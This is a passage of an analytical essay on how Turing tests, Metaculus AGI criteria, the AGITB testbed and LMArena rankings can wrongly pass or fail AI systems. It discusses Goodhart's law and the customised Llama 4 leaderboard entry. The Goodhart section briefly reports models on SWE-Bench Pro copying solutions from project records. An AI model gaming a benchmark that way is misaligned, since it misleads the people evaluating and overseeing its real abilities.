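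No program ever won the silver medal. In 2014 a British AI society, the AISB, took over the contest and was to hold it "in perpetuity" at Bletchley Park, as one of that year's judges recalls in *Who's there?*. The last traditional contest took place there in 2018. In 2019 members of the public chatted with bots they knew to be bots, with no humans for comparison, and by 2020 the prize was defunct. This left a problem for a Metaculus question that uses the silver medal as one of its four criteria.

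### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

Kapor bet $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. Their bet was the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for long-range wagers. The winner's chosen charity gets the money.

The two men set out their reasons in *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). Kapor argued that people learn mostly through experience, that much of what they learn never reaches a book, and that a smart judge could expose a machine by asking about it. Kurzweil thought that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain in time. He also argued that no set of tricks could get a machine with less than fully human intelligence through a properly designed test.

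*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Each of three judges interviews one computer and three human foils by text message, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours across all judges. Each judge then labels each candidate human or machine and ranks all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes only if at least two judges call it human and its median rank equals or exceeds those of at least two foils.

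The ranking is the harder part for a flawless imitator. Without ties, it would finish in the top two of the four candidates half the time. Ties count in the computer's favour, which raises its chances. Over all possible rankings by three judges, an average of 2.25 of the four candidates meet the condition, so the imitator passes with probability 2.25/4, or 56%.

If the organisers secretly replaced the computer with a fourth human, that person would also fail 44% of the time. A standard that rejects so many humans is too strict for a test of human-level ability, at least when it depends on a single round.

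If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the verdicts add little to the ranking test, because any computer that passes the ranking test also passes the verdict test. But the rules don't tell judges how many machines to name. If every judge called the two lowest candidates machines, the imitator's chance of passing would fall to 50%. A suspicious panel could call all four candidates machines, and the computer would fail even if it had ranked first. The ranking test guards against judges who call everybody human.

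Two hours of questions on any subject make it much harder for a machine to hide behind a persona such as Eugene's, but they also force it to keep up an invented life story for longer. The rules let all candidates make up their life stories, though Kurzweil conceded that most people cannot invent a completely convincing one and keep it consistent. The test therefore requires a skill that many generally intelligent people lack, which makes it more likely that a generally intelligent machine will fail.

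### Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test

Barnett's Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), sets stricter requirements for participants. Judges and foils must have expert knowledge of current AI systems and how they fail. The judges must do their best to expose the machine, and the foils to show that they are human. This rules out players who pretend to be bots for fun, as some did in "Human or Not?", and judges who spend their time chatting about the weather.

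The pass mark is much more generous. At least 50% of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the foils. With five foils, that means beating only one, so the machine satisfies any judge who doesn't rank it last.

A flawless imitator has a 5/6 chance of avoiding last place among six candidates. Suppose there are three judges, and it passes if at least two of them don't rank it last. The probability that it avoids last place with all three is 125/216, and with exactly two it is 75/216. It therefore passes with probability 200/216, or about 93%.

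A machine that is far from flawless can pass Barnett's test. Barnett's own example of a pass has five foils and at least half the judges naming a foil as their best guess for the impostor. The other half may correctly name the machine, although a judge who guessed at random would do so only one time in six. If 10 of 20 judges picked it out, the odds against their doing so by luck would be more than a thousand to one. The machine would still pass, even though the judges as a group had shown that they could tell it from a person.

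A lenient pass mark can be justified when every human in the test is working against the machine, because it makes some allowance for a capable system that acts imperfectly or knows too much. But the mark doesn't have to be this low. With 30 judges and five foils, a tester could require that no more than ten judges identify the machine. A flawless imitator would then pass about 99% of the time, and a machine that each judge had an even chance of identifying would pass about 5% of the time. But with each judge spending two hours with each candidate, the test would take 360 hours of interviews.

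The organiser also needs to fix the numbers of judges and foils in advance. With three judges but only one foil, a flawless imitator's chance of passing drops from 93% to 50%, because it has to beat the only human there. Changing these numbers could therefore make the test much harder or easier, even with the same pass mark.

Barnett's criteria are loosely worded in other places too. They count a test as "long" if the AI "communicates with judges" for at least two consecutive hours, which could mean two hours with each judge, as in the wager, or two hours split among ten judges at 12 minutes each. The wager requires foils whom the judges don't know, personally or by reputation. Barnett's criteria have no such rule, though AI experts are quite likely to know each other, and a judge could recognise a colleague's style. Metaculus administrators would have to settle such points, since they decide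 whether a test was well designed and free of cheating.

### The same machine under all three rules

The wager and Barnett's question have the longest interviews, but their pass marks differ most. The table shows this using a simple model in which each judge has some chance of spotting the machine and otherwise guesses. For the wager, the figures cover a single trial in which judges call only their lowest-ranked candidate a machine. For Barnett's question, they assume five foils and three judges.

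| | Flawless imitator | Each judge spots it 40% of the time | Each judge spots it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner silver medal | 69% | 35% | 5% |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| Barnett's question | 93% | 50% | 7% |

All three rules would fail an obvious machine, but they give different results for better ones. A machine that the judges often spot has nearly the same chance of passing under Barnett's rule as a flawless machine has under the wager. In practice, the rules would also affect how often judges spot a machine. One that 40% of judges spot in 25 minutes would presumably do worse against experts with two hours.

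The chances of passing also depend on whether the judges decide independently. Judges may share ideas of what a person sounds like, so a machine with one fixed personality might strike all of them as human or all of them as odd. If the judges always agreed, a flawless imitator's chances would be 50% for the medal, 50% for the wager and 83% for Barnett's question. The order of the three tests hardly changes, but a second judge would add no information.

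### What the wager leaves to a committee

Kurzweil and Kapor knew they could not foresee everything, so they left the details to a committee. Each man takes one seat or names someone to fill it. These two members choose a third, or the Long Now Foundation does if they can't agree. Since the first two will often want opposite things, the third member may decide the bet.

The committee picks the judges and foils, writes their instructions and decides how to prevent cheating. It doesn't have to choose experts, but whether it does matters a lot. Where the rules don't cover an issue, the committee must follow Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which offers little guidance on most of these points.

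The biggest gap in the rules is the lack of a method for combining trial results. A session consists of "at least three" trials, each with its own interviews and votes. If the trials are independent, the committee's choice of how to combine the results matters more than most of the clauses Kurzweil and Kapor wrote.

| Rule for combining three trials | Flawless imitator passes | Machine that judges spot 40% of the time passes |
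|---|---|---|
| Pass all three | 18% | 2% |
| Pass at least two | 59% | 16% |
| Pass at least one | 92% | 58% |

Requiring the machine to pass all three trials would give Kapor a good chance of winning even against a perfect machine, while accepting any one pass would favour Kurzweil. The committee could instead pool the rankings from all the trials and compare the machine's average with the foils', which would make better use of 72 hours of interviews. It should choose the rule before the first trial. It should also decide whether the same judges serve throughout, because judges who have already met the machine do not give independent verdicts.

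Kurzweil may get more than one attempt. He or any committee member can call a session before the final one in 2029 if they raise the money, although the foundation may refuse to run more than two early sessions. He wins the bet if a computer passes any one session. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a flawless imitator would have a 93% chance of passing at least one of three sessions.

Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable. In both cases, they can make changes only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or at odds with Turing's intention of detecting human-level intelligence. At least one clause will probably need revising. It defines a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, including by "the use of an external computer". On a strict reading, this could disqualify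 judges, foils and committee members who use a chatbot at work.

"Unfair" and "Turing's intention" are broader grounds for changing the rules. Kurzweil could argue that a machine which fails because it knows too much, or because it won't lie, has shown the intelligence Turing was looking for. Kapor could reply that they agreed to bet on successful deception. While both men are available, either can block a change, so whoever benefits from the existing wording can keep it.

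### The bet and the forecasts

Neither man thought Eugene Goostman's success in 2014 settled the bet. When the Long Now Foundation asked whether the test had been rigorous enough to do so, Kapor answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil, who stood to win the bet, found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. Business Insider reported that he told readers the test was still the right measure of human-level intelligence "with the right rules".

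The bet's page showed no winner in April 2026. Passes by GPT-4.5 and other models in 5- and 15-minute games don't count, since only a session under the wager's rules can decide the bet. In September 2026, Kurzweil still stood by his forecast of about 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

Forecasters mostly expected Kurzweil to win, but their confidence varied widely. In October 2025, the 525 participants in another Metaculus question, Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020), put the chance at 85%. A month later, a question with the same title stood at 55% on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing*. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with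 Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays out only on an announcement by the Long Now Foundation, had stood at 60% in July 2025. These figures are at least a year old and predate GPT-6 Astra.

The 85% forecast looks high beside a flawless imitator's 56% chance of passing one trial. It would make sense if forecasters expected several sessions, a lenient rule for combining trials, or a machine that the judges prefer to real people. Kapor could also concede, a possibility traders discussed on Manifold's *AGI When?*. One argued that nobody would train an AI to lie well enough to pass, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. GPT-4.5's success with a persona makes that doubtful, though its games lasted only five minutes.

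Forecasts for Barnett's own test were more cautious, despite its generous pass mark. The median date moved from 7 February 2029 in February 2025 to 10 May 2029 that October, despite eight months of progress in AI. In October, the forecast chance of a pass before 2030 was only a little better than even. One likely reason for this caution is that nobody has to organise Barnett's test, whereas the wager's rules provide for a final session in 2029. His question can stay open for years after a machine becomes able to pass, because no one has gathered the experts and published the result.

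## The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI": four criteria, and an old video game left over

A Turing test, however strict, covers only what a system can do in conversation. On 18 January 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the date of a system that could pass one and do three other things as well. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question as it stood in March 2023. The system must:

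1. Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win" the Loebner silver medal.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading. Anthony suggests the WinoGrande set, or a comparable one on which people score 90% or more.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 this took a score of 600. The system may use only images of the exam pages.
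4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from visual input and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the video game. This requirement excludes a bundle of separate programs, each built for one of the tasks. Anthony did not intend it as a test of introspection.

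Anthony described all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. That is doubtful for the SAT, since about three quarters of the students who take it score below the 75th percentile.

### Three criteria that look finished

By early 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought the video game was the only criterion AI had not met. In February he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He made the same point on 10 March, according to Smith's *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (2026).

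But Mollick's three successes came from three different models, and the question requires one system to meet all the criteria. AGI Society drew the same distinction in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous mathematical conjecture within days of the claims about GPT-6 Astra. A stronger internal model had found the proof, so the result was not evidence that Astra could have found it. A current model can probably match what the three older ones did, but someone has to test it.

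The Turing test criterion was meant to test whether a system could hold up in open conversation. A system can still pass even though the Loebner contest has ended, because Anthony asked only for a test "of the type" that would win the medal. GPT-4.5 has the best-known claim to a pass, because it won 73% of its games in Jones and Bergen's experiment. But Metaculus administrators read the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because Loebner judges had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, which makes GPT-4.5's claim harder to accept under that reading.

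The end of the Loebner Prize still makes the question hard to resolve, because nobody now holds a regular event that could show whether a system would win the silver medal. Metaculus closed a separate question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "ambiguous" in March 2025.

In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only adversarial one. A fixed exam gets easier as models improve, but a judge can look for whatever weakness is left. A judge could then have asked GPT-4 to play a board game by text, which it did badly. A judge can also bring up a topic that a commercial model refuses to discuss and see whether the answer sounds like company policy. Others expected the video game, Montezuma's Revenge, to be the obstacle. On Manifold's *Will we reach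 "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of the game and the requirement of a unified system.

The adversarial argument is stronger than Mollick's list suggests. GPT-4.5 passed with judges who rarely looked for its weaknesses, so the criterion, as the administrators interpret it, is still unsettled.

The Winograd schemas were the test of common sense. In a typical one, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the reader has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, and grammar doesn't help with either version. By 2020, language models were scoring about 90% on small sets of these sentences, partly by picking up which words tend to occur together. WinoGrande introduced about 44,000 new problems and filtered out many that such associations could solve, which is why Anthony asked for a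 "robust" version.

Mollick seems to have credited GPT-3 with meeting this criterion too early. In OpenAI's own paper, GPT-3 scored 88% to 90% on the original schemas but at most 78% on WinoGrande. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, just short of the required 90%. Later models have very likely passed that mark, though developers now seldom report the score. The test would be cheap to run, but its problems have been public since 2019, so a high score today could partly come from memorization.

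### The SAT and its vanished clause

The SAT criterion was meant to test whether a system could solve problems laid out for human readers, with diagrams and formulas on a page. In 2020, programs struggled even to read such a page. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, at about the 89th percentile, well above the required 75th. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) describes the achievement as roughly 75% accuracy, but the criterion refers to the share of students a system outscores. OpenAI also gave GPT-4 the questions as text, with images only where a question needed them, whereas Anthony's wording requires the system to read everything from the page.

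In March 2023, a stricter condition allowed the system "less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data", along with other mathematics problems if they were arguably distinct from the SAT. The limit was a safeguard against contamination, since it would have stopped a developer from training a model on hundreds of past papers and then presenting the result as mathematical ability.

However, the limit would have wrongly failed some models trained on much of the public web. Full practice papers are free online, with copies and worked solutions on many other sites, so a model could easily be trained on more than ten. GPT-4 may have failed for this reason, even if its mathematics was good enough. Nobody outside OpenAI could check, because the company had not published its training data. To be sure of meeting the condition, a developer would have had to find and delete SAT papers before training,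 and had little reason to do that for a forecasting question.

Later versions of the question leave out the limit. It is unclear exactly when or why it was removed, though someone in an online debate still cited it in 2024 as one of the main obstacles to a yes. Removing it made the criteria easier to meet, so forecasts from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

It also brought back the error that the limit was meant to prevent. Exam papers from 2015 to 2020 are the most likely to be in a model's training data, along with their answers. A better fix would be to write a new paper in the old format and set the pass mark by giving it to students, so that the number of old papers in the training data wouldn't matter.

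### Montezuma's Revenge

The game came out in 1984. The player runs, climbs and jumps through an underground maze, and loses a life for one badly timed jump. It was notorious among researchers in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The first points come only after a long series of correct moves to reach a key, so a program that starts with random moves almost never earns a reward it can learn from. The criterion therefore represented exploration and planning with very little feedback.

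Forecasters once expected an AI to become competent at Montezuma's Revenge in June 2019, according to the last estimate in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017). *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) noted on 1 April 2020, less than eleven weeks after the weak-AI question opened, that Google DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. But Agent57 could only play Atari games, and it needed up to about 80 billion frames of experience to reach that standard. Anthony's limit of 100 hours allows 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second.

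Requiring a system to explore all 24 rooms is stricter than requiring it to finish the level. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) maps the first level as a triangle of rooms with four keys. Finishing it requires visits to at least 15 rooms, because a player has to collect three keys and save two of them until the third-to-last room. A system that played perfectly and took the shortest route would still fail the criterion, because it would leave nine rooms unexplored.

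Programs built for exploration can find every room, but usually not in time. In *TopoExplore* (2026), an established method called Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of its runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 million frames to get there, or about 194 hours of play, which is nearly twice the limit. The paper's new method did about as well, with 60% and 43 million frames. The best-known version of Go-Explore also jumps back to saved positions in the game, which no player can do with a joystick.

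General-purpose models had the opposite problem. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the game without any training. The model identified the need to fetch the key but could not carry out the moves, and it scored zero, against 4,753 for a human player. In January 2025, koratkar (2025) got OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a computer through its screen, to play a simplified first level with a little help, though it had trouble with spatial relationships.

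The resulting essay, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, considers the question resolved "in spirit" since 2020, chiefly because of GPT-3 and Agent57. Together they showed impressive range, but GPT-3 couldn't play Atari games and Agent57 couldn't hold a conversation, so they are a good example of what the unity clause excludes.

Models have improved a great deal since Operator. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a current model can work out an unfamiliar game, although ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based and Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time. Slow thinking need not be a problem, because a tester can pause the game between frames and the limit applies to hours of play. An agent that chose an action every four frames would make 5.4 million choices in 100 hours, which would cost $5,400 at a tenth of a cent each. A large developer could easily afford this, so the lack of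 a demonstration may be due more to low interest than to inability.

Even after a successful run, people could dispute whether the system had "learned" the game. Agent57 learned by adjusting its parameters as it played. A language model could keep its parameters fixed and write notes to itself between attempts, much as a person might. But it has probably also read maps and walkthroughs of a game this old, and could follow them. That would meet the requirement to explore the rooms but show little about the model's ability to explore. Testers could avoid this by rearranging the rooms and keeping the rules the same. They would also have to say whether the system must visit all 24 rooms in one game or can add them up over many, as in the TopoExplore experiments.

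The harness raises a similar problem for unity. If engineers supply a program that turns each frame into a list of coordinates, that program interprets the image for the model. The result looks less like what Anthony calls "cobbled together" if the model writes the program itself. In an extreme case, a model could write and train its own Atari agent, then describe the agent's progress in plain English. The model would meet Anthony's examples of unity, although a separate program had played the game. Anthony and two AI experts of his choice would have to decide whether this counts, since the rules settle contested cases by their majority vote.

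### A date that moved later while models improved

The median forecast has moved a long way in both directions. Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. The table gives later figures from Metaculus, and some for its companion question on "general AI". The middle half runs from the date by which a yes has a 25% chance to the date by which it has a 75% chance.

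| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI, median | Middle half | General AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | November 2025 – December 2029 | – |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | January 2026 – May 2030 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | – |
| February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 – March 2032 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 | 8 November 2030 |

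Neither question had resolved by the last of these dates. In the year to June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although models improved quickly.

The median forecast date can move later without anyone becoming more pessimistic, because each month that passes without a yes rules out the forecasts for that month, leaving only later dates. In September 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of a yes before 10 January 2026, 50% before 16 April 2027 and 75% before 19 May 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about 34% of it had expired by 20 June 2026. Half of the remaining 66% lay before about May 2029, so the passage of time alone would have moved the median to that month. Metaculus's median in June 2026 was almost a year earlier.

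Forecasters may thus have become more optimistic over those months, even as the date slipped. Another possibility is that some had stopped updating their predictions. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning the game in under 30 minutes. Late in 2025, its forecast still gave a 25% chance to dates before 26 April 2025, which had already passed. Forgotten predictions like these would keep a median date earlier than it would otherwise be.

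The passage of time does not explain every move. Between September and the end of October 2025, the median moved six months later, though only a few weeks of possible dates had expired. Some forecasters must have changed their minds, or new ones must have joined with later dates.

General disappointment with AI does not convincingly explain the move up to June 2026. It should have pushed back the companion question too, yet that median moved two months earlier between February and June. Perhaps forecasters had noticed that the game and the defunct prize could delay a yes however good the models became, obstacles the companion question does not have. But most of the companion question's forecast dates lay in 2030 or later, so the passage of time barely affected it either. The comparison therefore cannot show whether these obstacles or the passage of time caused the move.

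In the latest Metaculus figures, the median date for weakly general AI moved more than nine months earlier, and the median for general AI moved more than two years earlier. Montezuma's Revenge could not explain both shifts, which suggests that forecasters changed their minds more broadly.

### The companion question on "general AI"

The companion question also has four criteria and the same unity clause. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio. It must be able to direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It must also solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark,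 on the first attempt, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copied an earlier version of the question.

The earlier version also required at least 75% in every MMLU subject. By February 2026 this condition was gone, so strength in one subject could make up for weakness in another. The old rule would have rejected many capable systems. A system with a 99% chance of reaching 75% in each subject would have had only a 56% chance of doing so in all 57, if the results were independent. Mistakes in the answer key made this worse, because even a system strong in a subject could lose marks for correct answers. But without the rule, a system can do no better than guessing in one or two subjects and still have a high average, which weakens the claim that it is general.

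The companion question resolves on whichever comes first: a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system has them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The weak-AI question also accepts a demonstration or a developer's statement, but it involves the author and experts only if someone contests the result.

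Accepting a developer's statement means that a yes need not wait for someone to organise a two-hour Turing test or buy a Ferrari kit. But it allows a false pass if the developer is confident and wrong. The statement has to say that a particular system meets the listed criteria, so OpenAI's president Greg Brockman did not meet the requirement when he said of AGI in September 2026, "I do think we're there". For the companion question, OpenAI would have to vouch for the system's work with a robot as well as its answers on a screen.

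Some people think that even the companion question is too weak. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether it would be absurd to call the system that resolves it AGI, and traders put the chance at 76%. The market's creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might still pass. As a rough standard for real generality, the creator suggested that the system should need only scale and resources to take on tasks such as running a company or developing new medicines. The percentage means little, because the market had only seven traders and depends on its creator's judgment.

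The worry is more persuasive than the market, because every task in the two questions takes a person hours or days at most. A system could pass them all and still be unable to manage a project over several months. The companion question is also too strict in one respect. Software that could do every office job but not control a robot would fail it, although such software would change the economy far more than a machine that builds model cars. A tester could fix both faults by adding a long project and asking about the robot separately.

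### Whether forecasters answer the wording or the title

People often quote these medians as dates for AGI, so it matters whether forecasters had the listed criteria in mind. An early version of the weak-AI question used a similar list to define "an artificial general intelligence", and the page's address still contains a title without the word "weakly". By 2023 the text defined only an "AI system", and "weakly" had been added to the title. Lifeboat still described the forecast in a headline that year as one for "human-like AI".

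Some users seem to think mainly about the title. In October 2025 the page listed factors that might change the date, ranked partly by votes. The most popular was a Chinese war with Taiwan. Others concerned power grids, computing contracts and AI agents that could complete long chains of steps. None of the top factors concerned Loebner judges, SAT papers or Montezuma's Revenge. But the votes are poor evidence of how careful forecasters reached their dates, since one popular entry was a joke about an AI at art school in Vienna.

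The order of the forecasts suggests that other forecasters do read the details. Another Metaculus question is about how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and its latest median was 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of 3 September 2027 gives early January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general AI". This order is surprising because a superintelligent system should already be general. Forecasters may expect a delay before anyone gets a robot to build the Ferrari and holds the Turing test. But the order could also be an accident, because different people answered the three questions and adding a median wait to a median date does not give a true median.

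Metaculus could separate forecasts of capability from forecasts of testing by asking, for each criterion, when a system will be able to meet it and when someone will publicly show that one has. If forecasters expect a model to be able to explore all 24 rooms of the game two years before anyone demonstrates it, they expect testing to lag capability by two years.

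## Passing a test by aiming at it: a proposed AGI test and a chatbot leaderboard

Few developers seem to have cared about Montezuma's Revenge, which may be why the weak-AI question stayed open so long. When developers care a lot about a test, false passes become more likely. A high score is evidence of an ability because the two usually go together in systems that nobody built for the test. But a developer trying to raise the score can use any method that works, and improving the ability is often the slowest and most expensive one.

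### Four ways for scores and abilities to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four versions of the law, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, because picking the highest score selects for luck as well as ability. If a developer tests twenty versions of a model and announces the best result, that result is partly due to luck.

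Extremal Goodhart happens when a score goes beyond the range where it was informative. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, that range ends at about 70%, because any higher score has to come partly from passing broken tasks.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a test score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so length may predict quality, but training a model to write longer answers doesn't make them more informative. Training on artificial puzzles in the style of a benchmark carries a similar risk.

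In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose aims differ from the tester's exploits the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. In AI testing, the exploiter is usually a developer who wants a high rank, but it can also be the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, models copied solutions from project records.

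A tester can calculate the size of the regressional effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 models whose true abilities average 60 points, with a standard deviation of 4. Each score equals ability plus noise, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. If both follow bell curves, the scores have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 60 + 1.87 × 5 = 69.3.

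Noise accounts for 36% (9/25) of the variance in the scores and, on average, for the same share of the winner's lead. About 3.4 of its 9.3 extra points are therefore luck, and its true ability is about 66. If the pass mark is 68, a model that scores 69.3 passes, even though there is about an 80% chance that its ability is below the mark.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest version to overcome, because a tester who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Here the tester would subtract 3.4 points from the winner's score. The tester could also give the winner a new set of questions, on which it would average 66. Neither method shows which of the 20 models is really the best.

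The correction depends on the errors following a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores can go with lower ability. Loopholes can produce such errors. If one of the 20 models had found a loophole worth 40 points, it would almost certainly come first, yet its expected ability would be 60, the average.

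### Twelve open tests and a learner that passed them

In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Šprogar (2025) proposed twelve requirements that any system with human-level general intelligence should meet. The Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB) has one test for each, and its code is public.

In each test, the system receives a stream of inputs, each a row of ten bits, and after each input it predicts the next. The tests contain no language or exam questions. Their design follows a theory that brains work by predicting signals from the senses.

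| Requirement | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Uninformed start | Begin in the same state in every fresh copy |
| Determinism | Reach the same state whenever it receives the same inputs |
| Trace | Still behave differently, after a long shared history, if its early inputs differed |
| Time | Reach a different state if two inputs arrive in the opposite order |
| Refractory period | Learn a repeating sequence only if no bit is on twice in a row |
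| Saturation | Eventually fail to learn some longer sequence, but still learn any valid two-step one |
| Temporal adaptability | Learn a signal that comes every seventh step, then one that comes every eighth |
| Content sensitivity | Take longer over some sequences than over others of the same length |
| Context sensitivity | Learn a sequence faster or slower depending on its past |
| Denoising | Use a familiar sequence to predict what follows a version with one wrong bit |
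| Generalisation | Apply a learned rule to an input it has never seen |
| Real-time liveness | Stay less than twice as slow after a long history as when fresh |

AGITB is extremely strict. A system has to pass all twelve tests, and nine of them are run 5,000 times each with no failures allowed. If the runs were independent, a system that succeeded 99.99% of the time would have about a 1% chance of passing all 45,000.

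Šprogar presents the requirements as necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. Even their necessity is doubtful, so the testbed could wrongly fail an intelligent system. The determinism requirement would exclude any system whose learning involves chance, and it isn't obvious why such a system couldn't be intelligent. Taken literally, the trace requirement calls for a memory that grows forever, which Šprogar concedes is impossible for a system with a fixed amount of memory. There is no human baseline either, because nobody can copy a brain and compare the copies.

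The proposed AGI test has already produced a false pass. In its generalisation test, the system watches patterns of active bits move one place at a time along a row, then has to predict the same shift for a new pattern. A designer can pass this test by building the shift into the system, so that it has nothing to learn. The test for an uninformed start doesn't catch this, because it compares fresh copies only with each other, and they all contain the same built-in rule.

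Šprogar also broke the testbed less blatantly, with a learner made of generic parts. It had a small neural network that trained as it ran, counts of which bits followed which, and a switch that fell back on those counts when the network was wrong. It also had a built-in preference for explaining each change as the shortest possible shift of the whole row. Šprogar tuned its settings against failures during development until it passed all twelve tests. Šprogar says the learner is "not intelligent in any meaningful sense".

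No part of this learner refers to a test, but the designer used knowledge of the tests to choose its parts and tune it. A developer with no wish to cheat could also fit a learner to the tests by fixing failures until none remained. Random inputs gave little protection against this. There are about 420 trillion valid repeating sequences of seven steps, far too many to memorise, but the designer only had to know what kinds of sequence would come up.

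Šprogar concludes that a pass means something only if the system's developers did not know the tests, and no such pass has been reported. The code has been public since April 2025, so developers would struggle to prove that they had not known the tests. If they had used a language model to write code, they might not even be sure themselves, because the model could have seen the tests in training.

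The tuned learner also makes the underlying hypothesis harder to refute. Šprogar says an unintelligent system that met all twelve requirements would disprove it, but on this view the learner doesn't count, because the tests it passed only approximate those requirements. Developers can still learn a lot from the faults that published tests like these reveal, though outsiders learn little from a pass. One small network, for example, could lose the ability to learn even two-step sequences after a long history.

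### Votes for chatbots, and the two versions of Llama 4

On LMArena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. It gives each model a strength and assumes that a model of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b). A model twice as strong as its opponent should therefore win two thirds of the votes. The method can rank models that have never been paired by using their results against shared opponents. On the published scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

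The votes measure which answers people like, which is very different from general intelligence. But a high ranking is valuable publicity, so developers have good reason to aim for one.

In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, and a version that people could not download took second place on LMArena. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The high-ranking version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Meta's launch announcement had mentioned an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417, but LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The software developer Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

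LMArena has a setting that adjusts for length and formatting, but it moved the customised version only from second to fifth. A reader who used it would still have expected far too much of the downloadable model. The drop to 32nd may exaggerate the difference in quality, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores.

Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Both statements can be true, because a developer can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers. LeCun also said he had had almost no involvement in the company's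 language models since the first Llama.

### How much private testing is worth

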